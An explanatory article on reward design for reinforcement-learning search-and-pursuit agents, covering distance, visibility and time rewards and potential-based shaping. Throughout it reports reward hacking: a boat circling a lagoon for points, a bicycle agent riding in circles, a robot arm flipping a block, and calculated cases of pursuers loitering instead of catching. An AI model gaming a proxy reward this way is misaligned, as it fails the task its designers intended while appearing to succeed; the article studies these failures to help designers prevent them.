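# Visibility, distance and time rewards for search-and-pursuit agents, and how they go wrong

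## Search-and-pursuit agents and the rewards that guide them

A search-and-pursuit agent is a robot or program that must find a moving target, close in on it, and then catch it or keep it in view. Examples include interceptor drones, camera robots that film a runner, and the computer-controlled guards that hunt the player in a stealth game. Much of the difficulty comes from the agent's limited view, since the target spends a good part of the chase outside the camera's angle or range, or behind something.

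*Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints* (Gonultas and Isler, 2024) traces the mathematical study of pursuit to the "Lion and Man" problem of the 1930s, in which a lion tries to catch a man in a circular arena as quickly as it can. Rufus Isaacs later analysed the "homicidal chauffeur" problem, in which a car with a limited turning circle tries to run down a pedestrian who can turn on the spot. His differential equations give exact answers for small games, but they quickly become hard to solve as the games get more complex. Isaacs only partly solved the game with two cars, and once the players can lose sight of each other, each has to consider every place where the other might be. Researchers turned to learning mainly because of these difficulties.

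Gonultas and Isler divide the job into search (locating the evader) and capture. Their pursuer is a small car that sees a 90-degree wedge reaching 7.5 metres, which covers at most about a ninth of its 20-by-20-metre arena at once. Other projects take on only half of the job. In *ViPER* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a team of robots wins by detecting every evader, without having to touch any of them. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) drops the search. Each of two 40-gram drones receives the other's relative position directly, and the pursuer only has to get close enough. The researchers flew the learned controllers on real hardware 42 times.

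### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, the usual training method for such agents, runs in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, its policy picks an action, the world moves on, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, in practice nearly always a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counted for less:

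$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 200 steps away for 13%. At $\gamma = 0.999$, they count for 90% and 82%. So a small change in $\gamma$ matters a good deal if the agent has to take a long detour before it gets a reward.

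The policy is trained by trial and error, without labels for the correct actions. The algorithm runs many episodes with some randomness in the actions, compares each result with a running estimate of the return, and makes the actions that preceded better-than-estimated results more probable. This takes a lot of practice. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated camera drone for 51.2 million steps, or about 24 days of flying at 25 decisions a second.

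The drone sees only a 64-by-64-pixel image with a depth reading and a mask that marks the opponent. Researchers call this partial observability because the observation leaves out things that matter for the next action. If the evader slips behind a wall, the current image is the same whether it went left or right. The policy therefore needs some memory of earlier images, which Louette and colleagues provide with a recurrent network that carries a summary forward from step to step. *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a policy that knows the full state of the chase to train one that does not.

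### Why a reward for the catch alone teaches so little

The obvious reward is sparse, giving the agent some points for a catch and nothing otherwise. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a reward is easy to write, since the designer only has to define success, but often impractical to learn from.

An untrained pursuer moves more or less at random. If none of its first thousand episodes contains a catch, all thousand returns are zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Gonultas and Isler describe this risk for their pursuer, a car that may never encounter the evader. They used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts easy. The pursuer began with all-round vision out to 10 metres, and they narrowed this to the real 90-degree wedge over the first quarter of training.

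The reward already penalized the pursuer at every step for its distance from the evader, but training still needed the curriculum. This is probably because the observation contains zeros in place of the evader's position when the evader is out of view, so the policy cannot connect changes in the penalty to anything in the observation.

The other common remedy is to add shaping terms, which are extra rewards for things that usually happen on the way to a catch. *Research on UAV Anti-UAV Strategies Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds distance and angle rewards to a simulated air-combat chase because the plain reward was too sparse. *Autonomous Drone Combat*, by Hansen, Louette and colleagues, gives an interceptor drone 300 points for hitting an attacker, plus a small reward at every step that grows as the two drones get closer. Almost every pursuit reward in current use similarly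 combines one large reward for the catch with a stream of smaller ones.

### One full reward, term by term

The reward that Louette and colleagues use is a good specimen, because it contains nearly every ingredient that designers reach for. The pursuer is a drone in an arena of 5 by 4 by 2 metres, sometimes with a wall across it that has a 1.5-metre gap. The evader follows one of four scripted behaviours, from hovering in place to dodging. An episode lasts at most 250 steps, or ten seconds. At each step the pursuer receives

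$$r_t = \kappa_a\left[\Phi(d_t) - \Phi(d_{t-1})\right] + \kappa_p\, v_t\, e^{-\kappa_\rho \rho_t} - \frac{1}{T} + R\,\delta_t - R\,(b_t + w_t) - \kappa_{br}\lVert W\omega_t\rVert$$

| Term | Symbols | Size with the published coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | $d_t$: distance to the evader; $\Phi(d) = e^{-d/d_0}$ with $d_0 = 0.5$ m; $\kappa_a = 3$ | about +2 in total for closing from 3 m to a catch |
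| Visibility | $v_t$: 1 if the evader is visible, else 0; $\rho_t$: its angle from the camera's axis; $\kappa_p = 0.02$, $\kappa_\rho = 1$ | up to +0.02 per step |
| Time | $T = 250$, the step limit | −0.004 per step, −1 over a full episode |
| Capture | $\delta_t$: 1 on a catch (within 0.2 m), else 0; $R = 10$ | +10 |
| Crash | $b_t$: 1 if the pursuer leaves the arena; $w_t$: 1 if it hits the wall | −10 |
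| Control effort | $\omega_t$: how fast the drone is rotating; $W$: weights that make turning left or right cheaper; $\kappa_{br} = 0.001$ | about −0.003 per step at full roll |

The signs given above for the time and capture terms are inferred, though the inference is fairly safe. Text copies of the paper run the two terms together behind a single minus sign, which, read literally, would subtract ten points from the pursuer's reward for every capture. But the paper describes pursuers that learn to capture as training increases the return. Two papers that share authors with this one, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues and Hansen and colleagues, also use closely related rewards that add the capture bonus.

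The approach term rewards the change in $\Phi$, a number assigned to each distance, and $\Phi$ is almost flat far from the evader. Closing from 3 metres to 2 earns about 0.05 points, while closing from 1 metre to the catch radius earns 1.6. The term therefore does very little to guide the pursuer across the arena but pulls it strongly over the last metre. In the arena with the wall, a wall-aware distance replaces the straight-line one. The designers also raised $\gamma$ there from 0.99 to 0.999, so that a catch on the far side of the gap would still have meaningful value when the drone has to start towards it.

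The visibility term rewards the pursuer only when the evader is actually visible, as indicated by the flag $v_t$. Without this flag, a pursuer could earn the reward by pointing its camera at a wall with the evader behind it, because the simulator always has the evader's position and can compute the angle $\rho_t$ through the wall. Even with the flag, a pursuer that watches the evader and never attacks still earns the reward, which at its maximum is five times as large as the time penalty.

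### What the designer wants and what the agent gets paid for

The task objective is what the designer wants, such as a quick catch with no damage to the drone. The formula above is a proxy reward, a stand-in for that objective that a computer can evaluate 25 times a second. The two never match exactly. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues define a catch as coming within a set radius, so a head-on collision at full speed counts as a catch. To discourage such collisions, they multiply the capture bonus by a factor that shrinks once the closing speed passes a safe threshold. This adds to the proxy a part of the objective that the definition of a catch left out. Other parts are usually missing too, and designers tend to discover them by watching an agent violate them.

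Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward while failing the task objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

There is also a formal version, which needs a yardstick. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from a reference policy $\pi_{ref}$ and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference did:

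$$J(\pi, R_{true}) < J(\pi_{ref}, R_{true})$$

where $J$ is the expected return. For a pursuit agent, the reference could be the simple rule "steer straight at the target", which Gonultas and Isler use as a baseline. The correlation condition restricts the definition to proxies that looked reasonable beforehand. A visibility reward might track success very well over ordinary chases and come apart from it only in the odd ones that a highly optimised policy seeks out.

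*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which credits the definition to Laidlaw and colleagues, applies the inequality to the best possible policy under the proxy. This test is narrower than applying the inequality to whatever policy training produced, and a lot of confusion about shaped rewards comes from the difference between the two.

### Two ways for a shaped reward to fail

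A toy case keeps the arithmetic small. A seeker moves around a floor with interior walls, which block both its path and its view, and looks for a target. A catch pays +10 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 200 steps, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A catch after $n$ steps is then worth $10 \times 0.99^n$ at the start: 8.2 after 20 steps, 6.1 after 50, 3.7 after 100. (The discount alone already favours haste, before the designer adds any time penalty.)

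If the designer adds a bonus that the seeker can collect at every step without catching anything, the discounted sum of those bonuses over 200 steps is 86.6 times a single bonus.

If the bonus is 0.2, idling earns 17.3 points, more than the 10 for an instant catch. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the wrong one, because it delays the catch as long as possible, and a better learning algorithm will only find that policy sooner.

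If the bonus is 0.02, idling earns 1.7 and a catch after 50 steps earns 6.1, so the policy that earns the most reward is the intended one. But if a seeker's random early movement never takes it around the wall, it experiences only episodes worth 0 or 1.7. It learns to idle, and may keep idling for the rest of training.

A seeker with a faulty reward and a seeker that is stuck in training look identical from the outside. To tell them apart, the designer can use the proxy reward to score a run of the intended behaviour, perhaps a scripted one. The reward is at fault if the learner's own behaviour scores higher than this run, and the learner is stuck if it scores lower.

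Both failures have occurred in experiments. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, and the agent did this instead of finishing the race. The clearest case of a stuck learner comes from Trott and colleagues. They rewarded an agent in a maze according to how close to the goal it ended up, with the highest reward for reaching it, so the best policy under this reward does reach the goal. In five training runs, the agent never reached it and instead learned to run along a corridor at the top of the maze and stop. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a milder version with robot arms. Adding a distance penalty made little difference to one task and badly hurt performance on another,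 which the paper attributes to a poor local optimum, meaning a behaviour that no small change improves.

Why doesn't the learner eventually notice the better option? Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out an answer for language models, in a simplified setting where the model picks one output from a list. In the simplest version, training raises the score behind each output at a rate equal to

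$$\text{probability of the output} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is then about −0.82. The model's score for the mediocre output grows about 90 times faster than its score for the best one, almost entirely because the model produces the mediocre output more often. As the mediocre output takes over, the average reward climbs towards 0.8. The best output's score then grows slowly, because its growth depends on a small advantage multiplied by a tiny probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. They also show that giving the mediocre output the same low reward as the bad ones can remove the delay, so a model can learn faster from a less accurate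 reward.

They then tested partial credit on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the outset, giving half a point for each could leave it satisfying only the easy one, even where it learned both from a reward for complete success alone. When the two were about equally easy, either reward worked. The theorem does not carry over directly to pursuit, because a chase involves hundreds of linked choices instead of one. Still, "get near the target and stop at the wall" looks a lot like a half-credit answer that an untrained pursuer finds easily.

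It is not always clear which of the two failures a real result shows. In the walled arena of Louette and colleagues, the pursuer hit the wall in roughly 35 to 40% of episodes in every training variant that learned to catch evaders, despite the ten-point penalty. The learner may not yet have mastered the gap, and Louette and colleagues do call wall avoidance a hard subproblem. But the reward may also make some crashes worth risking. A pursuer that caught the evader in six flights out of ten and crashed in the other four would average +2 from the capture and crash terms, against about −1 for one that stayed out of sight until time ran out. Settling the question would require a pursuer that flies the gap safely, scored with the same formula.

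## Rewards for getting closer

Distance is the natural basis for a reward in a chase. A simulator can compute it exactly at every step, it has to shrink before a catch, and its changes give feedback even to a pursuer that has never caught anything. Designers turn it into a reward in about five ways. All of them favour approach over retreat, but they differ in how much a pursuer gains by backing off and approaching again, and in how much future reward it gives up by making the catch.

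### Five formulas for one idea

In the table, $d_t$ is the distance to the target after step $t$, $k$ is a positive weight, and $D$ is the largest possible distance in the arena. The totals are undiscounted.

| Form | Reward at step $t$ | What an episode adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | $-k\,d_t$ | a loss for every step, larger the farther away the agent is |
| Closeness term | $k\,(1 - d_t/D)$ | a gain for every step, larger the nearer the agent is |
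| Two-sided progress term | $k\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$ | $k$ × (starting distance − final distance) |
| One-sided bonus | $k\,\max(0,\ d_{t-1} - d_t)$ | $k$ × every metre of approach, including ground covered twice |
| Closing speed | $k\,(\mathbf{v}_p - \mathbf{v}_e)\cdot\mathbf{u}$ | roughly proportional to the two-sided total |

Suppose a seeker closes from 10 metres to 4, drifts back to 8, and then closes to 2. The two-sided term rewards it for 8 metres, its net gain. The one-sided bonus rewards it for 12, because it counts the stretch from 8 metres to 4 twice and doesn't penalise the retreat.

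In the closing-speed formula, $\mathbf{v}_p$ and $\mathbf{v}_e$ are the velocities of the pursuer and evader, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector pointing from one to the other. Closing speed multiplied by the length of a time step is nearly the same as two-sided progress. The formula must include the evader's velocity. If a designer rewards only the pursuer's own speed in the evader's direction, a pursuer running at 2 metres per second behind an equally fast evader earns the full reward while the gap stays the same, and the two could circle an arena this way indefinitely.

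Gonultas and Isler use a distance penalty for their car-like pursuer, together with a time penalty and a large payment at the end. With their published coefficients, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1000 & \text{on a catch} \\ -1000 & \text{when time runs out, at step 500} \\ -(1 + d_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Over a long chase, the per-step penalties outweigh the 1,000 points gained for a catch or lost for a timeout, so the distance penalty does much more than guide the pursuer toward the evader. A pursuer that averages 10 metres from the evader loses 11 points a step, or about 5,500 points by the time the clock runs out, before the final −1,000. If it catches the evader at step 100 after averaging the same distance, its total is about −100. The two totals differ by 6,400 points, of which 4,400 come from the per-step penalties and only 2,000 from the catch reward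 and timeout penalty. These sums leave out discounting, which would shrink the later penalties and the final reward or penalty.

A team of pursuers needs a rule for whose distance counts. Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems*, gave all the pursuers in a simulated swarm the same reward, based only on the nearest one:

$$r_t = -\frac{\min(d_{\min},\ d_o)}{d_o}$$

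Here $d_{\min}$ is the distance from the evader to the closest pursuer, and $d_o$ is a cap. The cap was the largest possible distance when the pursuers could see everything, and 20 units when they could see the evader only within that range, in a world 100 units across. With the lower cap, the reward stayed at −1 until a pursuer came within 20 units. Since only the nearest pursuer counts, the others can hang back to cut off escape routes without lowering the reward. Catching the evader earns no bonus, but it ends the episode and so stops the penalties.

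### Circles that count as progress

The best-known failure of a distance reward comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which a simulated rider had to stay upright and reach a particular place. Staying upright was difficult even on its own. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that sensed the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing. It could twist the handlebars or shift its weight, and its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

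Randløv and Alstrøm first tried rewarding the agent for riding towards the goal, without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) slide talk *Policy invariance under reward transformations* quotes their diagnosis that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

Suppose the reward was proportional to the distance gained and the goal lay outside the circle. Each lap of a circle of radius $r$ then takes the rider $2r$ metres closer to the goal and $2r$ metres back again, but only the approach affects the reward. A lap is $2\pi r$ metres long, so the rider earns the reward for $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, of a metre of approach for each metre ridden, whatever the radius. Riding straight at the goal earns about three times as much per metre, but only until the rider arrives. If the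 goal is a kilometre away, a circling rider's total passes the approach reward of a direct ride after about 3.1 kilometres and keeps growing. Whether circling was the best policy therefore depends on how long a ride could last and how large the reward at the goal was.

Some retellings of the bicycle case differ from the original report. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* says the bicycle went in "tiny circles", though a lap at the reported radii is between 126 and 314 metres. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), attributes the circling to a reward for balancing that accumulated while the agent avoided the risk of turning towards the goal. That could happen, but it would need a different fix. A penalty for riding away corrects a reward given only for approaching the goal, but it does nothing about a reward for staying upright. The experimenters' own description suggests that the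 missing penalty was the cause.

David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. According to Parr, the agent "vibrates", touching the ball over and over without ever trying to score, which is a smaller loop than the bicycle's. The story comes from a personal communication to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the retellings include no numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle example. The mechanism is still clear, because the robot gets a reward for every touch, loses none by letting the ball go, and can touch it again a moment later.

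The boat race that Krakovna and colleagues describe, from the game CoastRunners, is much better documented. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

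The targets worked like a shaping reward, but they were part of the game's own scoring system, not something OpenAI had added to help the agent learn. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The failure depended on the targets reappearing, because if each one had given points only once, the agent would have gained nothing by circling the lagoon again.

### Why every loop pays

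These cases share a piece of arithmetic, which is easiest to prove for the one-sided bonus. Let an agent pass through a series of situations and end up exactly where it began, with the target also back in its original place. Call the distances along the way $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_n$, with $d_n = d_0$. Add up all the decreases in distance and call the total $A$. Add up the sizes of all the increases and call that total $B$. The distance finishes where it started, so

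$$A - B = d_0 - d_n = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad A = B = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B).$$

If the distance changes at all during the loop, $A + B$ is greater than zero, and so is $A$. The one-sided bonus gives a total reward of $kA$, so every closed loop earns a positive reward unless the agent's distance stays constant. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies each bonus by a positive number. No bonus becomes negative and at least one stays above zero, so the total is still positive.

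The two-sided term gives a total reward of $k(A - B)$ around the same loop, which is zero before discounting. Parr gives this as the intuition for a general rule that a shaping term is safe from cycling if its rewards cancel around every cycle. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace several well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack this structure. Their remedy is potential-based shaping, which has it by construction.

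A loop with a positive net reward doesn't always earn more than finishing the task. Klassen's slides give an example in which a row of positions leads to a goal worth 100, with a penalty of 1 for each step and a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. One step right and one step back nets $(3 - 1) - 1 = +1$. Without discounting or a time limit, enough of these pairs outweigh any goal. If the bonus were below 2, each pair would lose points, and the step penalty would keep the agent moving toward the goal. In general, a time penalty cancels a loop only if it subtracts more per lap than the bonus adds.

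In pursuit, the agent doesn't have to back off itself to collect the reward again. Whenever the evader dodges and widens the gap, the pursuer earns reward for closing it again, so a pursuer that repeatedly lets the evader slip away can earn more than one that catches it on the first attempt.

A reward that counts only decreases in distance can also accumulate when nothing moves, because of measurement error. If the errors at each step are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and its positive part averages $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 5 centimetres and 25 readings a second, a drone hovering motionless would collect a bonus for about 70 centimetres of approach every second. Under a two-sided term, which also penalises increases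 in distance, the errors largely cancel.

A designer can keep the bonus one-sided and still remove the loops by giving it only when the seeker beats its closest approach so far in the episode. The total bonus then can't exceed $k$ times the starting distance. The proof above no longer applies, because this record is now part of the situation and the agent can't restore it to an earlier value. However, the policy needs to observe the record, or moves that look identical to it will earn different rewards. After an early near miss, the seeker also gets no bonus until it comes closer still, which could take most of a chase. The plain one-sided bonus stopped learning altogether in a 2026 grid experiment, which is another reason to be wary of it.

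### Staying near instead of finishing

An agent can also collect distance rewards without going in circles, by getting close and staying there. Whether it gains from this depends on a seemingly minor detail of how the reward is calculated.

The rewards $-d_t/D$ and $1 - d_t/D$ always differ by exactly 1, and both increase by the same amount when the agent moves a metre closer. If every episode lasted 200 steps, the extra 1 per step would add the same amount to every policy's return and wouldn't change which policy is best. But a catch usually ends the episode, which spares the agent further penalties under the first reward but stops it from collecting more reward under the second.

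The toy seeker from earlier, with $R = 10$ for a catch, $T = 200$ steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, shows how much income is too much. Suppose the closeness term pays a flat amount $c$ per step. (A real one varies with distance and pays best just outside the catch radius, so that is where a waiting seeker would hover.) Two seekers both collect $c$ for the first $n = 50$ steps. One then makes the catch and receives $R$, while the other goes on collecting until time runs out. The discount up to step 50 affects both equally and cancels, so waiting wins if

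$$c\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-n-1}\right) > R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > \frac{R\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{\,T-n}}.$$

With 150 steps left, $\gamma^{150}$ is 0.221, and the threshold is $0.1 / 0.779$, or about 0.13. A per-step reward slightly above one-hundredth of the capture bonus is therefore enough to give the seeker a higher return if it never catches anything.

| Settings | Waiting beats a catch at step 50 if $c$ exceeds |
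|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.99$, $T = 200$, $R = 10$ | 0.13 |
| same, but $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.50 |
| same, but $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.072 |
| same, but $T = 100$ | 0.25 |
| same, but $T = 500$ | 0.10 |
| same, but $R = 100$ | 1.3 |
| same, but $\gamma = 0.999$ and $T = 1{,}000$ | 0.016 |

The threshold rises in proportion to the capture bonus $R$. With the 300-point bonus that Hansen and colleagues use and $\gamma = 0.99$, an interceptor could receive almost 3 points a step for closeness before waiting became better than capturing, however long the episode. Extending the time limit lowers the threshold, but never below $R(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.10 in the toy case, because discounting makes rewards hundreds of steps away count for little.

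Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, as Louette and colleagues did to make a detour worthwhile, cuts the safe closeness reward in the toy case by almost half. If the designer also allows longer episodes, which detours tend to require, the safe reward falls to an eighth of its original value. Louette and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding approach through a two-sided term, which gives a hovering drone no further reward.

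The formula also counts the capture bonus in full, which is right only if the catch is certain. If the final lunge succeeds only half the time and otherwise ends in a crash that earns no reward, the bonus has an expected value of 5, and the threshold drops to 0.064. A reward that looked safe with a slow target can then favour hovering when the target is fast.

### Catching at the last moment

So far the choice has been between a catch at step 50 and no catch at all. A skilled seeker has other options, since it could also catch the target later. The total discounted reward for a catch at step $n$ is

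$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(R - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

If $c$ is below $R(1-\gamma) = 0.10$, the bracket is positive and its discounted value shrinks with every step of delay, so the seeker should catch the target as soon as it can. If $c$ is above 0.10, the bracket is negative and delay increases the total. At $c = 0.12$, catching the target at step 50 earns 10.8 points and never catching it earns 10.4, so this reward would pass the comparison above. But loitering beside the target and catching it at step 199 earns 11.7.

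A designer who tested this seeker by counting catches would miss its loitering, which shows up only in the time to capture. To loiter this way, the seeker has to know how late in the episode it is. Some pursuers have that information. Gonultas and Isler, for example, include a time index in their pursuer's observations. Their pursuer has no reason to loiter, though, because it loses at least a point at every step, even at very close range.

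The formula also applies to a seeker that rocks back and forth beside the target under a one-sided bonus. If each step of approach gives a reward of $b$ and the seeker approaches on every second step, it averages roughly $b/2$ per step. Rocking until time runs out then yields more reward than a catch at step 50 once $b$ exceeds about 0.26, twice the threshold for sitting still under a closeness term.

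### A swarm that circled its target

All these thresholds are calculated rather than observed. The boat found a stream of small rewards worth more than finishing, but it earned them for targets rather than distance. The bicycle never got near its goal. The closest observed case in pursuit comes from Hüttenrauch and colleagues, but it has a different cause.

Ten pursuers trained against an evader that moved twice as fast, in a world without corners, where anything that leaves by one edge reappears at the opposite one. The evader followed a fixed strategy. In the successful runs, the pursuers spread out until the evader had nowhere useful to go, formed a ring around it, and tightened the ring until one of them was close enough to catch it. In other runs, they learned to circle the evader and never caught it.

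How often training produced a catching policy depended on how the neural network summarised each pursuer's observations of its teammates. The summary has to be a fixed size, and Hüttenrauch and colleagues compared three ways of computing it, with 16 training runs each. Averaging over the teammates produced a catching policy in 10 runs, a weighted average that favours larger values in 6, and taking only the largest values in 4. The other 28 of the 48 runs did not produce one.

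The reward was the same for all the swarms, and it was never positive. Pursuers that circle at a distance lose a little reward at every step, while a catch stops the loss, and the successful swarms caught the evader quickly. Catching the evader is therefore the best policy under this reward, and the circling swarms got stuck during training in what Hüttenrauch and colleagues call the sub-optimal solution.

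The distance penalty may still have helped to get them stuck. Suppose the nearest pursuer begins 30 units away and the ring settles at 6. Forming the ring has already removed 80% of the penalty per step, and closing in can remove only the remaining 20%. A pursuer that breaks formation to lunge also opens a gap for an evader with twice its speed, and if the evader gets through, the penalty rises sharply again. Small variations on the ring would therefore mostly lower the learner's reward. A bonus for the catch, like the 1,000 points that Gonultas and Isler give, would increase the reward for closing the last few units, but the swarm experiments with a single evader didn't include one.

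In a larger version of the task, with 50 pursuers and five evaders, Hüttenrauch and colleagues dropped distance from the reward. The swarm got a point for each evader that had a pursuer within 3 units, and each caught evader reappeared at a random place. The pursuers still learned to catch evaders. They could hardly avoid early successes, because 50 pursuers scattered at random have about 13% of that arena within reach at any moment.

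## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

A two-sided progress term takes back on the retreat what it gave on the approach, so circling earns nothing. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell turned this bookkeeping into a theorem. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the chase. A state here means everything the simulator tracks, such as the positions of both players and the direction of the camera. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its task reward plus

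$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent trains with. Whatever Φ is, a policy that is optimal under the combined reward is also optimal under the task reward alone, and the reverse holds too. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

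A poorly chosen potential Φ, such as one that favours the wrong end of the arena, will waste the agent's time, but it does not change the optimal policy.

### Why the extra reward cancels

The proof takes one line of algebra. Add up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

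Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum. The step that arrives there contributes $+\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ and the step that leaves contributes $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence this term because it depends only on where the episode began.

In this four-step chase, the seeker approaches the target, slips back, approaches again and catches it. The discount factor γ is 0.9, a low value chosen to keep the discounting visible.

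| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 1 | 1.600 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3 | 0.9 | −1.170 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 0.81 | 1.944 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 (catch) | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.729 | −4.374 |
| Total | | | | | −2.000 |

A seeker that stays at a potential of 2 for three steps and then makes the catch receives −0.2 three times and −2 at the end. Its discounted total is also exactly −2.

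Shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every episode with a given start, so the difference in expected return between any two policies stays the same. Therefore, as Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, but a pursuer with a camera sees only part of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the guarantee still holds, because the cancellation happens on every path, however the agent chose its actions. Φ can even depend on things the agent never observes, such as the position of an evader behind a wall.

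### No other form is safe in every environment

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the other half of the theorem with a three-state example modelled on the original proof. An agent at A can go straight to C, where the episode ends, or take a detour through B. A shaping reward gives 1 point for the direct route and, after discounting, 3 points for the detour. No potential could produce this difference, because potential-based shaping gives every route from A to the end the same total, $-\Phi(A)$.

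Now suppose the task itself gives 1 point for going straight to C and nothing for the detour. The direct route is the right choice, but with shaping it earns 2 points and the detour earns 3. The choice reverses because the task reward is only half the gap between the two shaping totals. Any shaping reward that isn't potential-based leaves such a gap somewhere, so it's always possible to build a task in which the shaping reverses the best choice.

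Designers rarely face an adversary, though, and they usually know the arena, the time limit and the size of the capture bonus. Many rewards outside the potential-based form are harmless for a particular task, as the toy seeker's closeness reward was when it was below 0.10 a step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, and this set is wider than potential-based shaping. Designers have to check a reward outside the potential-based form against the actual environment, and check again whenever the environment changes.

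### What happens at the end of an episode

The cancellation leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ behind unless the last state has a potential of zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with two goals to show how this term can change the agent's preference. One goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Withholding the shaping reward on the final step doesn't help, because the states just before the two goals can have the same imbalance in potential. Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops fixes the problem.

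For a pursuer, this means that the last step subtracts any positive potential it has built up. Suppose Φ is $3e^{-d/0.5}$, the approach potential of Louette and colleagues with its weight included. At 0.3 metres from the evader, Φ is 1.65, so a catch from there earns 10 − 1.65 = 8.35 points. This deduction cancels the shaping reward the pursuer collected on the way in. A crash from the same spot loses the same 1.65, so a potential can't make crashing worse than catching, and any penalty for crashes has to be part of the task reward. With a negative potential, such as minus the distance, the last step earns a bonus instead, even if it is a step into a hazard.

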